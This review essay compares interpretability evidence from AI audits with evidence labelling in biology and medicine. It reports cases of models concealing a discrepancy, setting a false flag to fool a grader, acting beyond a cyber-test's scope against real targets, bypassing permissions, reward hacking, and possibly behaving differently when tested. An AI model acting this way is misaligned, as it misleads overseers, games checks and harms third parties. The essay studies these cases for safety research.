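In another investigation, researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and rigged its code tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool. They also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone.

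An attribution graph supports the first part of this account, because a feature for "ends in 91" outweighed a feature for "ends in 92". The links in such a graph are gradient estimates, so a more direct test would be to suppress the "91" feature in the original model and check whether the model then reports 492. The conclusion about intent has less support, because it relies on deception not appearing in the earlier descriptions, and an NLA can miss things.

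The paper's best causal test uses a toy problem. Under the model's instructions, even numbers earn a reward, but the user asks for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gives an even number, whereas without the reward statement it always gives an odd one. The statement therefore influences the answer, and the NLA descriptions mention it although the model never does. The researchers took the description at the last token of the reward statement, changed "reward" to "penalty", and had the NLA convert both versions into activations. They then steered the model at that token with the difference between the two activations.

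Steering this way produced odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector, and every answer was still a number. A direction related to reward at that token therefore affects the answer. The result is weaker evidence that the original description was accurate, since the same edit to any text about rewards might have given a similar direction.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present only NLA descriptions for one case from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had instructions not to use macros in a program, but it used one anyway and added a line setting "No_macro_used" to true. In the descriptions, this line is a trick to mislead a grader. A reader might well suspect the same from the transcript, which contains the instruction, the macro and the false line. Testing whether the model added the line *because* it expected a grader would require changing that expectation.

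### Awareness of being tested

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. Auditors therefore look for *evaluation awareness*, which is easy to spot when the model writes that it suspects a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for awareness that the model doesn't state. In one test, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer who planned to replace it was having an affair, which gave it an opportunity for blackmail. The model declined to blackmail him and didn't mention a test, but an NLA description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

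A systematic measurement used NLA descriptions at 50 random tokens of each transcript. A transcript counted as aware if a grading model found a reference to testing in any of the 50 descriptions. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware, and in 7 of those 10 the model never voiced a suspicion.

The measure flags a transcript if the grader flags any one of its 50 descriptions, so it is vulnerable to rare grading errors. If the grader wrongly flagged 1% of descriptions at random, the measure would flag about 40% of transcripts that contained no awareness. The researchers therefore also applied it to 50 transcripts of real coding work. It flagged only two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. False alarms could still be more common on benchmark questions, where a description might mention an exam format just because the text looks like an exam.

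Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers tested whether their measure changed in situations where the belief should change.

| Test | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations against real use | The source of the transcripts | Low awareness in real use, higher on many evaluations |
| Steering | The activations at every layer | Awareness rose or fell as intended on all six evaluations |
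| More realistic prompts | The wording of the user's prompts | Awareness equal or lower on all eleven evaluations, with several differences within noise |

The steering result is partly circular. The researchers computed the steering vector from a prompt stating that the model was being tested, then added it at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the NLA was partly describing what they had added. Transcripts from the original audit provide better evidence. On three evaluations, steering away from test awareness also made the model less likely to write that it suspected a test. The realistic prompts avoid the circularity too, although rewriting a prompt also changes its format, which the NLA's descriptions might reflect.

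Together, the tests make it likely that NLAs detect something related to being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that the measure and the belief move in the same direction, and warn that a score of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. All three tests used awareness as the outcome, so they don't show whether awareness made the model behave better. To find that out, researchers would have to suppress awareness and score the behaviour.

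### Causal claims in system cards and incident reports

Anthropic has run experiments of this kind. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025), who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, cites Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in a Claude Sonnet model as an example of useful research, because simple steering worked better there than more complex methods. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes a later version of the experiment, in which researchers suppress the model's internal representations of being tested and check whether its behaviour changes.

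The summaries at the front of system cards are less clear about evidence. In the summary for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic writes that the model's internal representations "appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage". Readouts can support this claim. In the next sentence, Anthropic makes a causal claim, that evaluation awareness has so far had only modest effects on behaviour. Readers can't tell from the summary that the two claims need different kinds of evidence.

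In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it "is aware that these actions are transgressive". This could mean that the concept of breaking a rule can be decoded from the activations during the action, or that the model uses the concept when it decides what to do. The choice of remedy depends on which is true. If the model already recognises that an action is forbidden but doesn't use that information in its decision, further training in recognising forbidden actions would probably achieve little.

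Evidence from a model's internals is becoming more important because written reasoning may reveal less. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, cites the system card's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also writes that investigations of incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" or on which factors in its situation drove its decisions. A readout can provide evidence about a model's thinking, but finding out what drove a decision requires an experiment.

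The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately left the model's internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model acted beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of being evaluated explains the improvement.

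More readouts would not resolve this, because a newer model could both be better trained and notice that it is being tested. An experiment that suppresses this awareness might. Suppose an older model misbehaves in 20% of runs and a newer one in 1%. If suppressing awareness raises the newer model's rate to 18%, awareness explains most of the improvement. If the rate stays near 1%, better training is the more likely explanation. The researchers would also have to steer with a random direction of the same strength, to check whether any disturbance of that size makes the model misbehave.

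In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), while its investigations were still under way, Anthropic attributed this incident and three others partly to "motivated reasoning". The explanation begins with "We believe", which is appropriate for a hypothesis, but it is still a causal claim. Investigators could test it by giving the model the same facts with a task that the convenient conclusion wouldn't help with, and checking whether the model still reaches that conclusion.

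### What activation readers add to the transcript

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested how much tools such as NLAs help with causal questions. Their automated pipeline, CHIVE, samples 30 model responses to each prompt and flags unexpected behaviour. An AI agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit. For example, a Gemma model made a coding error, apparently because a function's parameter names misled it. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the error.

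These experiments provide questions with measured answers. The researchers showed a predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, a transcript and one proposed edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also make five calls to an NLA, an SAE or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations). None of these predictors did better than one that had only the transcript. This held for two target models and three families of predictor, and after manual and automated attempts to get more out of the tools.

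The tools sometimes helped. In the Gemma example, an NLA description mentioned generating a random integer "between min and max", which pointed to the parameter names. But other outputs missed the relevant information or were misleading. Most outputs described both the suspected cause and the behaviour, which were usually already visible in the transcript. Almost none described the connection between them, so the predictor had to infer a causal relationship from correlations.

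Karvonen and colleagues apply this result to Anthropic's system cards. One card contains the claim that a model viewed its bypass of a permission system as legitimate. They point out that this is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have bypassed the permissions had it not seen this as legitimate, so the claim implies a counterfactual. They conclude that causal claims based on such tools are only suggestive until someone tests them by changing the prompt or the activations. They also note that many readings are taken after the model has acted, and that a representation of past deception may be very different from an intention to deceive.

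The experiment is limited evidence about audits. It mostly covered simple behaviours, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in short stories, whereas an auditor may be investigating an attempt to fool a grader, which might have a clearer internal representation. The predictors could read activations but couldn't steer. The measured answers concern edits to the prompt, so they show which parts of the input matter but not which internal features do.

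Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs clearly helped in a different test. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. For example, it added chocolate to recipes and concealed why. AI auditors with an NLA could identify the reason without seeing any training data, while SAEs didn't reliably help. In a typical success, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and found an NLA description that connected the chocolate to known biases of reward models.

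The two results are compatible because the tests measured different things. To succeed with the Haiku model, an auditor had to show that the model contained knowledge of these biases, which a readout can reveal. In CHIVE, the predictor had to forecast the effect of a change. The Haiku researchers had also planted the cause, so they could recognise a correct answer without an experiment. In an ordinary audit, nobody knows the correct answer in advance, and a convincing description may be wrong.

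### Monitoring needs only a correlation

*Reward hacking* means satisfying a task's scoring system without doing what the designers wanted. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, studied three open models on three benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of runs. This count includes reciting a memorised solution when the instructions were to solve the problem. The researchers located a direction in the activations from the difference between average activations on simple synthetic code examples, and built probes to detect hacking. The probes caught cases that language models missed when reading the written reasoning, and worked well outside their training data.

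As one test of whether the signal is a real concept or a spurious correlation, Goodfire looked at which internet texts activate the direction most. These included a passage about manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests and another about a machine-learning system that cheated by hiding information. This is good evidence that the direction isn't just tracking a quirk of the code examples. But the evidence is still observational, so it doesn't show that the direction causes hacking, or that the models "know" what they are doing in any sense beyond the information being decodable from their activations.

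A monitor can work even if neither of those things is true. Goodfire proposes pausing a run when the probe detects hacking and using the probes to find broken or impossible tasks. Both uses depend on how often the probe is right.

The share of a probe's alarms that are correct depends on how common the behaviour is as well as on the probe. Suppose a probe flags 90% of runs with hacking and 5% of honest runs. If half of all runs involve hacking, 95% of its alarms are correct. If only 1% of runs do, about 15% of its alarms are correct, and reviewers spend most of their time on false alarms. A developer therefore has to measure a probe's error rates on the runs it will monitor, and measure them again after further training changes the model.

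Developers already use the same approach against misuse. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* describes probes from Google DeepMind that matched or outperformed Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing 8% of traffic on to Gemini gave fewer errors than using Gemini for everything. Anthropic has a similar system for requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

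### From detecting a behaviour to fixing it

A direction that detects a behaviour well may still work poorly for changing it, as the truth probes showed. If Goodfire wanted to reduce hacking by removing the hacking direction, it would need a new experiment that measured both the remaining hacks and any loss of ability on honest tasks.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested individual neurons from open models separately as detectors and as steering directions. They chose each neuron by what activates it and what it contributes to the output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did.

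Their companion paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), shows how much a neuron's effect on the output can differ from what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the name "John" to the output both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of the text that activates it doesn't mention John, so an auditor searching the descriptions for "John" would miss the neuron. Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off and found that they usually had to change many of them before a model got a fact wrong. Removing one neuron that contributes to a behaviour therefore may not stop that behaviour.

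Comparing a model before and after training is another common way to find candidates for a fix. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for models that had become misaligned after further training. The first step selects the SAE features whose activations differ most between the two versions. This narrows the search considerably, but a feature may have become more active as a result of the bad behavior, in which case suppressing it would leave the cause in place.

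### Claims that something is absent

An audit often has to support a negative conclusion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that unnoticed, severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in general is "very unlikely". It gives four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training process itself, and the results of the alignment assessment. One of its listed limitations is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

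Suppose a model has a 5% chance of having a hidden problem, and an assessment would find such a problem 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm. A clean result then lowers the chance to about 1%. If the model recognises half of the tests and behaves well in them, the assessment finds the problem only 40% of the time, and a clean result lowers the chance to about 3%. Internal evidence about whether a model recognises tests can therefore affect how much confidence a clean result justifies, even though it doesn't itself establish that the model is safe.

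Negative readouts are poor evidence unless the detection rate is known. On the blackmail test, the NLA measure found less awareness than the model had expressed in writing. It examined only 50 tokens of a long response, and even the descriptions of tokens next to a written suspicion showed no sign of suspicion. Results also depend on the layer. In the Haiku audit, descriptions from NLAs trained on a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward-model biases as a general phenomenon, but those from NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through didn't. An auditor who had picked the later layer could have reported that the model had no such concept.

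Researchers can measure a detection rate by planting a problem, as Anthropic did with Haiku and as Wu and Che did with their reference atlas. The rate applies only to problems like the planted one, and a problem that arises by accident may look different.

A model that does badly on a test may still have the knowledge being tested. Developers use "unlearning" methods to try to remove hazardous knowledge from models, then test the models with questions on the subject. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they examined appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A low score supports the claim that the model no longer gives the answers under test conditions, which is weaker than the claim that the knowledge is gone.

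The same caution applies to searches of transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems. It later learned that this search had missed a set of transcripts in which the models had internet access, and it found a fourth case among them. Anthropic then ran a broader search of roughly 481 million transcripts, in which a first filter flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the four known cases again and no others of similar or greater severity.

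This search provides much stronger evidence than the first, mainly because it covers more. A search that catches only half of such cases would still find all four known ones one time in sixteen, so finding all four offers limited reassurance. A larger set of planted cases would give a better estimate of how many cases the search misses.

### Is success on a task enough?

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) explains why a Google DeepMind team gave up trying to reverse-engineer models completely. The team now works directly on safety problems and measures progress with *proxy tasks*, which have checkable results and stand in for the real goal. They advise starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and trying more complex ones only if those fail. On this view, an audit tool is good if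 it helps auditors succeed at realistic tasks.

This approach is useful because it requires a comparison. Karvonen and colleagues could tell that activation readers added no benefit only because they included a predictor that saw just the transcript, and they note that most case studies in system cards lack such a comparison. Careful wording wouldn't have revealed the lack of benefit, since a system card could describe every NLA finding as "decodable" and still leave readers unaware that the transcript alone would have led to the same conclusion.

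The two NLA experiments support Joshi and colleagues' objection that success on a test set may not carry over to new prompts. In CHIVE, NLAs didn't help explain why models behave as they do, though someone who knew only about the Haiku audit would expect them to. The choice of proxy task matters because success on it is evidence about questions of the same kind.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a proxy task can include an intervention. If researchers score a tool on how well it predicts the effect of an edit, a good score is evidence about causes, even if nobody understands how the tool works. A good score for flagging bad transcripts supports only the tool's use as a monitor. The main disagreement is about behaviour that is too rare or too dangerous to test, such as large-scale sabotage. The pragmatic approach has less to offer there, because no proxy task closely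 resembles such behaviour. Laboratory interventions don't fully solve the problem either, since researchers still have to assume that the mechanism they found would operate in the real situation.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that pursuing results on tasks leaves less room for understanding. It gives NLAs as an example, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and the description may be invented. This is a serious objection to using a description as proof of what a model believed. It matters much less when a description only suggests where to look. For example, the malformed training examples behind the Russian answers would have been just as real if a lucky guess had led to them.

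## Evidence labels in biology and medicine

Auditors would be less likely to mistake a readout for a cause if every stored number were labeled with its kind of evidence. Biologists and medical researchers have used such labels for years. The labels mostly help, but some sort evidence by something other than whether researchers observed or intervened, and others become useless once somebody merges the numbers.

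### Gene Ontology's evidence codes

The Gene Ontology (GO) is a shared vocabulary for what genes do. Curators and programs use it to write *annotations*, which link a gene to a term for something such as a function or a location in the cell. According to Gene Ontology's *Guide to GO evidence codes*, every annotation includes a code for the kind of evidence that supports it. The codes fall into six groups: experimental, phylogenetic (inferred from evolutionary relatives), computational, author statements, curators' statements, and automatically generated annotations.

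Each annotation also cites a specific reference. If two papers support the same function by different methods, each gets its own entry and code, so nobody has to decide how to average the two. The data files use three-letter codes, which are easy to filter by. The Alliance of Genome Resources' *Evidence codes* gives the example of users who want to separate annotations confirmed in a laboratory from those inferred from evolution.

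An interpretability researcher might expect "experimental" to mean that somebody changed a gene and watched what happened. Often it doesn't. Mouse Genome Informatics' *Gene Ontology Annotations* lists these two codes together under "Experimental":

| Code | What supports the annotation | Closest equivalent in a model |
|---|---|---|
| IMP, "inferred from mutant phenotype" | What happened when researchers knocked out, silenced or overexpressed the gene | Intervention effect |
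| IEP, "inferred from expression pattern" | When or where the gene is active | Readout |

*Experimental-confirmation and functional-annotation of predicted proteins in the chicken genome* describes IMP (inferred from mutant phenotype) in a table, and PANTHER's *Confidence Codes* describes IEP (inferred from expression pattern). A biologist who keeps only the experimental annotations still has both interventional evidence, such as IMP, and observational evidence, such as IEP. LinkML's *GOEvidenceCode*, a machine-readable list of the codes, has eight yes/no flags, including "Is Experimental" and "Is High Throughput", but none records whether the researchers intervened.

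These evidence codes suit biologists, who mainly want to separate laboratory results from inferences. The same division would be useless for a language model, because every number about its internals comes from a computer. A dataset of features could also require a code on every entry, but it would need different codes.

The wiki version of the guide, also called *Guide to GO Evidence Codes*, cautions users not to consider a code in isolation from the term. Seeing a protein in the cell nucleus under a microscope is excellent evidence of its location but poor evidence of its function. Similarly, an activation record can fully support the claim that a feature is active on French text, but not the claim that it makes the model answer in French.

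*A guide to best practices for Gene Ontology (GO) manual annotation* (2013) gives a total of 126 million annotations, of which curators had made 1.1 million by hand. Anyone who downloaded the whole collection and ignored the evidence codes had a dataset that was more than 99% computer-generated. That proportion doesn't show how much their results suffered, since a computed annotation can be correct.

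People may be tempted to ignore the codes because filtering by them can remove most of the data. In the same figures, the manual annotations covered 2,226 species, while the full collection covered more than 374,000. Someone studying an obscure fish would probably have had nothing left after filtering. Feature datasets have this problem too. A user who filters Neuronpedia's downloads for measured intervention effects gets almost nothing. Labels are much more useful when there is enough evidence of each kind to choose from.

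### STRING's combined score

STRING is a database of links between proteins that bind to each other or take part in the same biological process. Its statistics page lists 59 million proteins from 12,535 organisms. The evidence for links comes in seven channels: text mining, experiments, curated databases, co-expression (whether the genes are active under the same conditions), and three that compare genomes. Each channel gives a link a score between 0 and 1. STRING merges these scores into a combined score, which it shows by default.

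The merging formula treats the channels as independent witnesses. Two proteins picked at random have some chance p of being linked, which STRING sets at 0.041. Each channel's score sᵢ already includes this chance, so the first step removes it:

sᵢ′ = (sᵢ − p) / (1 − p)

The second step works out the probability that at least one channel is right:

s′ = 1 − (1 − s₁′)(1 − s₂′)…

The last step puts the chance p back once:

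s = s′ + p(1 − s′)

STRING's *How are the scores computed?* has a worked example in which scores of 0.621 for experiments and 0.585 for text mining combine to give 0.836. The first row of the table shows this example. In the second row, the 0.621 comes from co-expression instead of experiments.

| Pair | Experiments | Co-expression | Text mining | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.621 | none | 0.585 | 0.836 |
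| C and D | none | 0.621 | 0.585 | 0.836 |

Nobody could tell from the combined scores that only A and B have any experimental support.

Real pairs are just as hard to tell apart. In *STRING combined score*, a question on the Biostars forum, a user lists the scores of two pairs from an older version of the database. IKZF2 and IKZF1 have a combined score of 0.587, with 0.576 for experiments. ZPBP2 and ZPBP have a combined score of 0.444 and no experimental score. STRING suggests a cut-off of 0.4 for users who want broad coverage, so both pairs would pass.

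A STRING user asked whether the scores for ZPBP2 and ZPBP were a bug, because their text-mining score is 0.890, twice their combined score. The likely explanation is that STRING corrects for proteins with similar sequences. It multiplies the text-mining score by 1 minus the similarity. The similarity here is 0.851, so the text-mining score drops to 0.13. Even a careful reader who has all the channel scores can misunderstand the combined score without knowing exactly how it is calculated.

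STRING has a serious argument for merging evidence channels. It calibrates every channel against the same collection of known biological pathways, so a text-mining score of 0.5 should be about as reliable as an experimental score of 0.5. It therefore advises most users not to filter by channel, and its website has no option to show only links with experimental evidence. The combined score estimates whether a link exists. According to STRING, it doesn't measure the size of any biological effect.

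That argument works because all seven channels address the same yes/no question, whereas readouts and intervention effects address different ones. A dataset could reasonably merge readouts and intervention effects into a score for whether a feature is related to refusal in any way, which would help people search. The same score would be misleading if used to judge whether ablating the feature changes refusal. Interpretability also has no agreed reference collection for calibrating such a score, although researchers could build one by ablating a random sample of features.

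The independence assumption would cause more trouble for features than it does for proteins. If three attribution methods each give a feature a score of 0.6, STRING's formula combines them into 0.93. But if all three methods explain the same probe, as in the sentiment experiment on GPT-2, the combined score should stay near 0.6.

Two of STRING's practices are worth copying. First, its download files keep the channel scores, and STRING's *Combining scores the right way* (2010) announced a script that drops unwanted channels and recomputes the total, so users can undo the merge. Second, STRING marks evidence transferred from a related species and lowers the score as evolutionary distance increases. A feature dataset faces the same situation when someone carries an ablation result over from a model to a fine-tuned version, where the result may still hold but nobody has measured it.

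### Randomised and non-randomised studies

In a randomised trial, researchers assign treatments by chance. In a non-randomised study, patients and doctors have usually chosen the treatment, so the people who took a drug may have been healthier to begin with. Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence, has a handbook with detailed rules for handling the two together. In its chapter *Including non-randomized studies on intervention effects*, Reeves, Deeks and colleagues (2024) recommend analysing studies with very different designs separately. Reviewers should therefore not combine randomised and non-randomised studies in one meta-analysis, which pools results into a single estimate.

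One of their reasons is that a very large study of poor quality, such as one based on routine records, can dominate smaller and better ones, as in the toy model. When studies are too different to combine, Reeves and colleagues recommend plotting all the individual results on one chart and leaving out the pooled estimate. A feature page could easily do the same.

They also want reviewers to record what a study did instead of what its authors called it. They discourage the word "observational" because people use it in different ways. Interpretability has the same problem with "ablation", which can mean several kinds of edit.

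#### GRADE's starting points

GRADE is a system for rating the certainty of a body of evidence as "high", "moderate", "low" or "very low". Randomised trials traditionally started at "high" and non-randomised studies at "low". Reviewers then lowered the rating for problems such as inconsistent results, or occasionally raised it.

Reeves and colleagues explain that non-randomised evidence now starts at "high", as randomised evidence does, if reviewers use ROBINS-I, a tool that checks a non-randomised study for specific biases by comparing it with an ideal trial. Non-randomised evidence still usually ends at "low" or "very low", but the reviewer now has to name the bias that lowered the rating, so a reader can disagree with the reason.

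The newer approach suits interpretability better. A fixed ranking that puts interventions at the top would give a high rating to a direction that DAS had trained for its effect, even if the patch worked through a pathway the model never uses. It would also give a lower rating to a probe used only for detection, even though detection needs no intervention.

#### How often the two kinds disagree

Salcher-Konrad, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Treatment Effects in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies of Pharmacological Interventions*, examined 346 questions about drugs for which earlier reviewers had pooled both kinds of study. That there were so many shows how often reviewers pool despite the advice. The non-randomised studies had no clear tendency to make drugs look better or worse. On individual questions, though, the two often differed:

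| Type of disagreement | Share of the 346 questions |
|---|---|
| One estimate at least twice as favourable as the other | 35.0% |
| Difference larger than chance would explain | 15.6% |
| Different statistical conclusions about the drug | 37.6% |
| Clear effects in opposite directions | 1.2% |

The 37.6% figure overstates the problem because two sets of studies can reach different conclusions just by having different numbers of patients. The 15.6% figure may understate it because a typical question had only three trials and two non-randomised studies, which is too few to detect moderate differences.

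The lack of an overall tendency suggests that a single adjustment may not correct readouts. If the errors go in both directions, subtracting the average error does not correct the estimate for a particular drug or feature.

Clear contradictions were rare in medicine, at 4 of 346 questions. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, probes and gradients contradicted each other in about a fifth of the clear cases. The comparison is rough, because many drug questions had no clear result on one side or the other. There is still good reason to expect readouts to do worse, because a non-randomised drug study at least includes people who took the drug, whereas recordings of a model may contain no state resembling the one an edit produces.

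#### When medicine relies on observation

Reeves and colleagues accept non-randomised studies mainly when the available trials don't fully answer the question, for instance because they were too short to reveal a rare side effect, or when nobody can run a trial, as with the effects of a new law. Reviewers stretch these exceptions. For example, *Effectiveness of pharmaceutical care interventions amid pharmacist role transformation in China* (2026) pools 5 randomised and 27 non-randomised studies because there were so few trials, though its authors compared the two groups of studies, found similar effects, and described the results as a source of hypotheses.

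Someone with a model's weights can rarely use either excuse. A researcher can run the same prompt with and without an edit, as many times as necessary and without harming anyone, whereas a patient can't both take a drug and not take it. The randomised trials in the survey by Salcher-Konrad and colleagues had a median of 100 participants, while Guo and colleagues ran about 43,000 ablations for one paper. Both excuses are more reasonable for outsiders without access to the weights, and for behaviour so rare that researchers can't reproduce it.

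Observational evidence is also useful in its own right. *GRADE guidance 24 optimizing the integration of randomized and non-randomized studies* lists estimating how common an outcome is outside trials as one way non-randomised studies can complement randomised ones. Activation records can similarly show how often a feature is active in ordinary conversations.

Weak evidence can also be enough for a decision. Reeves and colleagues point out that low-certainty evidence of a rare but serious harm may justify withdrawing a drug, particularly if patients have a good alternative. By the same reasoning, a developer might delay a release because of a worrying readout from a feature. The developer would be acting on a risk and wouldn't need to claim that the feature causes the behaviour.

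### What "associated" has come to mean

Some medical journals restrict causal language according to study design. According to *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*, a review of how researchers analyse risk factors, *JAMA* allows causal language only for randomised trials, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* doesn't allow it for observational studies. If such rules worked, readers could infer the kind of evidence from the wording.

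In *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research*, Haber, Wieten and colleagues (2022) examined the wording of 1,170 non-randomised studies published in 18 leading journals between 2010 and 2019. For each study, reviewers found the sentence in the abstract that linked the exposure (such as a diet) to the outcome (such as a disease), and rated how strongly it implied causation. Two reviewers rated each sentence independently, and a third made the final decision.

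| Causal implication | Sentence stating the finding | Recommendation for action, where there was one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 5.3% |
| Weak | 34.2% | 19.0% |
| Moderate | 33.2% | 42.8% |
| Strong | 18.7% | 33.0% |

Only 9 of the 1,170 abstracts used "cause" as the main linking word, while 45.7% used a form of "associate". Yet 26 of 47 reviewers thought that "associate" alone carried at least some causal meaning. When reviewers read it in a full sentence, they found a causal implication 78.6% of the time. "Associate" was also the most common linking word in a comparison group of 105 randomised trials, so readers can't use it to identify the kind of study.

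About a third of the abstracts recommended an action. In 44.5% of these, the recommendation implied causation more strongly than the finding did. For example, a paper might report that people who eat more of some food have less heart disease, and then advise people to eat more of it. The finding is an association, but the advice makes sense only if the food prevents the disease.

Haber and colleagues suspect that years of telling researchers to "just say association" have made the word mean more than association. Their survey can't confirm this because it is observational and has no comparison with journals that never discouraged causal words. The ratings are also subjective. The two independent reviewers gave the same rating only 35.1% of the time, and their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.29, well below the 0.56 that language models reached on the claims in interpretability papers. Haber and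 colleagues treat the disagreement as a finding, because readers who interpret a word differently will draw different conclusions from it.

Other surveys have found very different rates. *Watch your language*, a study of veterinary research, cites one that found causal language in 31% of observational studies of obesity and nutrition, and another that found it in 60% of social work studies whose designs didn't justify it. The rates aren't directly comparable because the surveys covered different fields and defined causal language differently.

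Haber and colleagues recommend that researchers state their estimand, including whether it is causal, and that reviewers spend less effort policing words. In a feature dataset, heading a column "association" therefore does little to prevent causal misreadings. Naming the measured quantity, such as "correlation between activation and refusal on 500 prompts, no edit", leaves less room for interpretation. The findings on recommendations matter particularly for audits, because an auditor can describe a feature as merely "associated with" deception and then propose suppressing it, which makes sense only if the feature helps cause the deception.

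### Perturbed and unperturbed cells

Single-cell biology is the closest parallel to interpretability, because researchers can intervene on thousands of internal parts and measure the rest. They use the gene-editing technology CRISPR to turn down one gene in each cell, then measure how active the cell's other genes are. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) turns two such experiments into a benchmark. Each cell has a label that gives the gene the researchers targeted or shows that they targeted none.

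The experiment with more targeted genes (622) has 162,751 cells, of which only 10,691 are unperturbed. Interventions therefore make up more than 90% of the data, whereas a typical feature dataset is mostly observational. Chevalley and colleagues also discarded cells in which the targeted gene was still too active, since the intervention had apparently failed. Edits to a model's activations don't need this check, because they set the exact value the researcher chose.

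The task is to infer which genes influence which others. Some methods received only unperturbed cells, and others received both perturbed and unperturbed cells, labeled as such. For each predicted link from gene A to gene B, the benchmark measures how far B's activity shifts in held-out cells where A was turned down. It also samples pairs that a method left unlinked and counts how often one gene did affect the other.

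The methods that used interventional data did no better than those that didn't, although in theory the extra data should have helped a great deal. GIES, which extends the older method GES to use interventional data, failed to beat GES. Chevalley and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement partly to scale, because most of the methods couldn't handle all the genes at once and had to work on small groups.

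A public competition then called for methods that made better use of the marks. *The CausalBench challenge* (Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues, 2023) reports the results, and the table shows some of them for the experiment with 622 targeted genes.

| Method | Uses the perturbed cells? | Average shift for predicted links (higher is better) | Effects among unlinked pairs (lower is better) |
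|---|---|---|---|
| GRNBoost | No | 0.133 | 12.6% |
| GIES | Yes | 0.155 | 18.3% |
| DCDI-G | Yes | 0.183 | 18.2% |
| BetterBoost | Yes, by direct comparison with unperturbed cells | 0.447 | 16.5% |
| Mean difference, top 1,000 pairs | Yes, by direct comparison with unperturbed cells | 0.590 | 17.0% |

The mean-difference method takes gene B's average activity in cells where gene A was turned down, subtracts B's average in unperturbed cells, and ranks the gene pairs by the size of the difference. It scores high partly because the benchmark scores links by almost the same comparison on other cells. The score shows that the effects are repeatable, but not that A acts on B directly, since A may act through a third gene.

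BetterBoost tests whether turning down A changes B, and also calculates how well A predicts B. It ranks pairs by the p-value of the intervention test and uses the prediction score only to break ties. Untested pairs get a p-value of 0.05, which puts them behind every pair with a clearer effect, and pairs that fail the test drop out. A strong correlation can therefore help rank untested pairs, but it can't override an experimental result. Someone ranking features for an audit could use the same rule, provided that the experiments were large enough for a failed test to be good evidence against an effect.

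Interventions seem to help more when the measurements are clean. *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference* (Sprengel and Velten, 2026) compared six methods on simulated and real cells. In a simulation with ten genes and no measurement noise, all the methods that used interventions beat GRNBoost2, which does not use them. The best scored 0.92 out of 1, against 0.53 for GRNBoost2. On real cells, most of this advantage disappeared and the plain mean difference tended to score highest.

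Researchers can read a neural network's activations without measurement error, as in the simulation, but a network is much larger. DCDI, one of the best methods in the simulation, didn't finish within 48 hours when there were more than 50 genes, and a single SAE can have 16,000 features. For now, directly comparing runs with and without an edit looks like the more practical approach for models as well.

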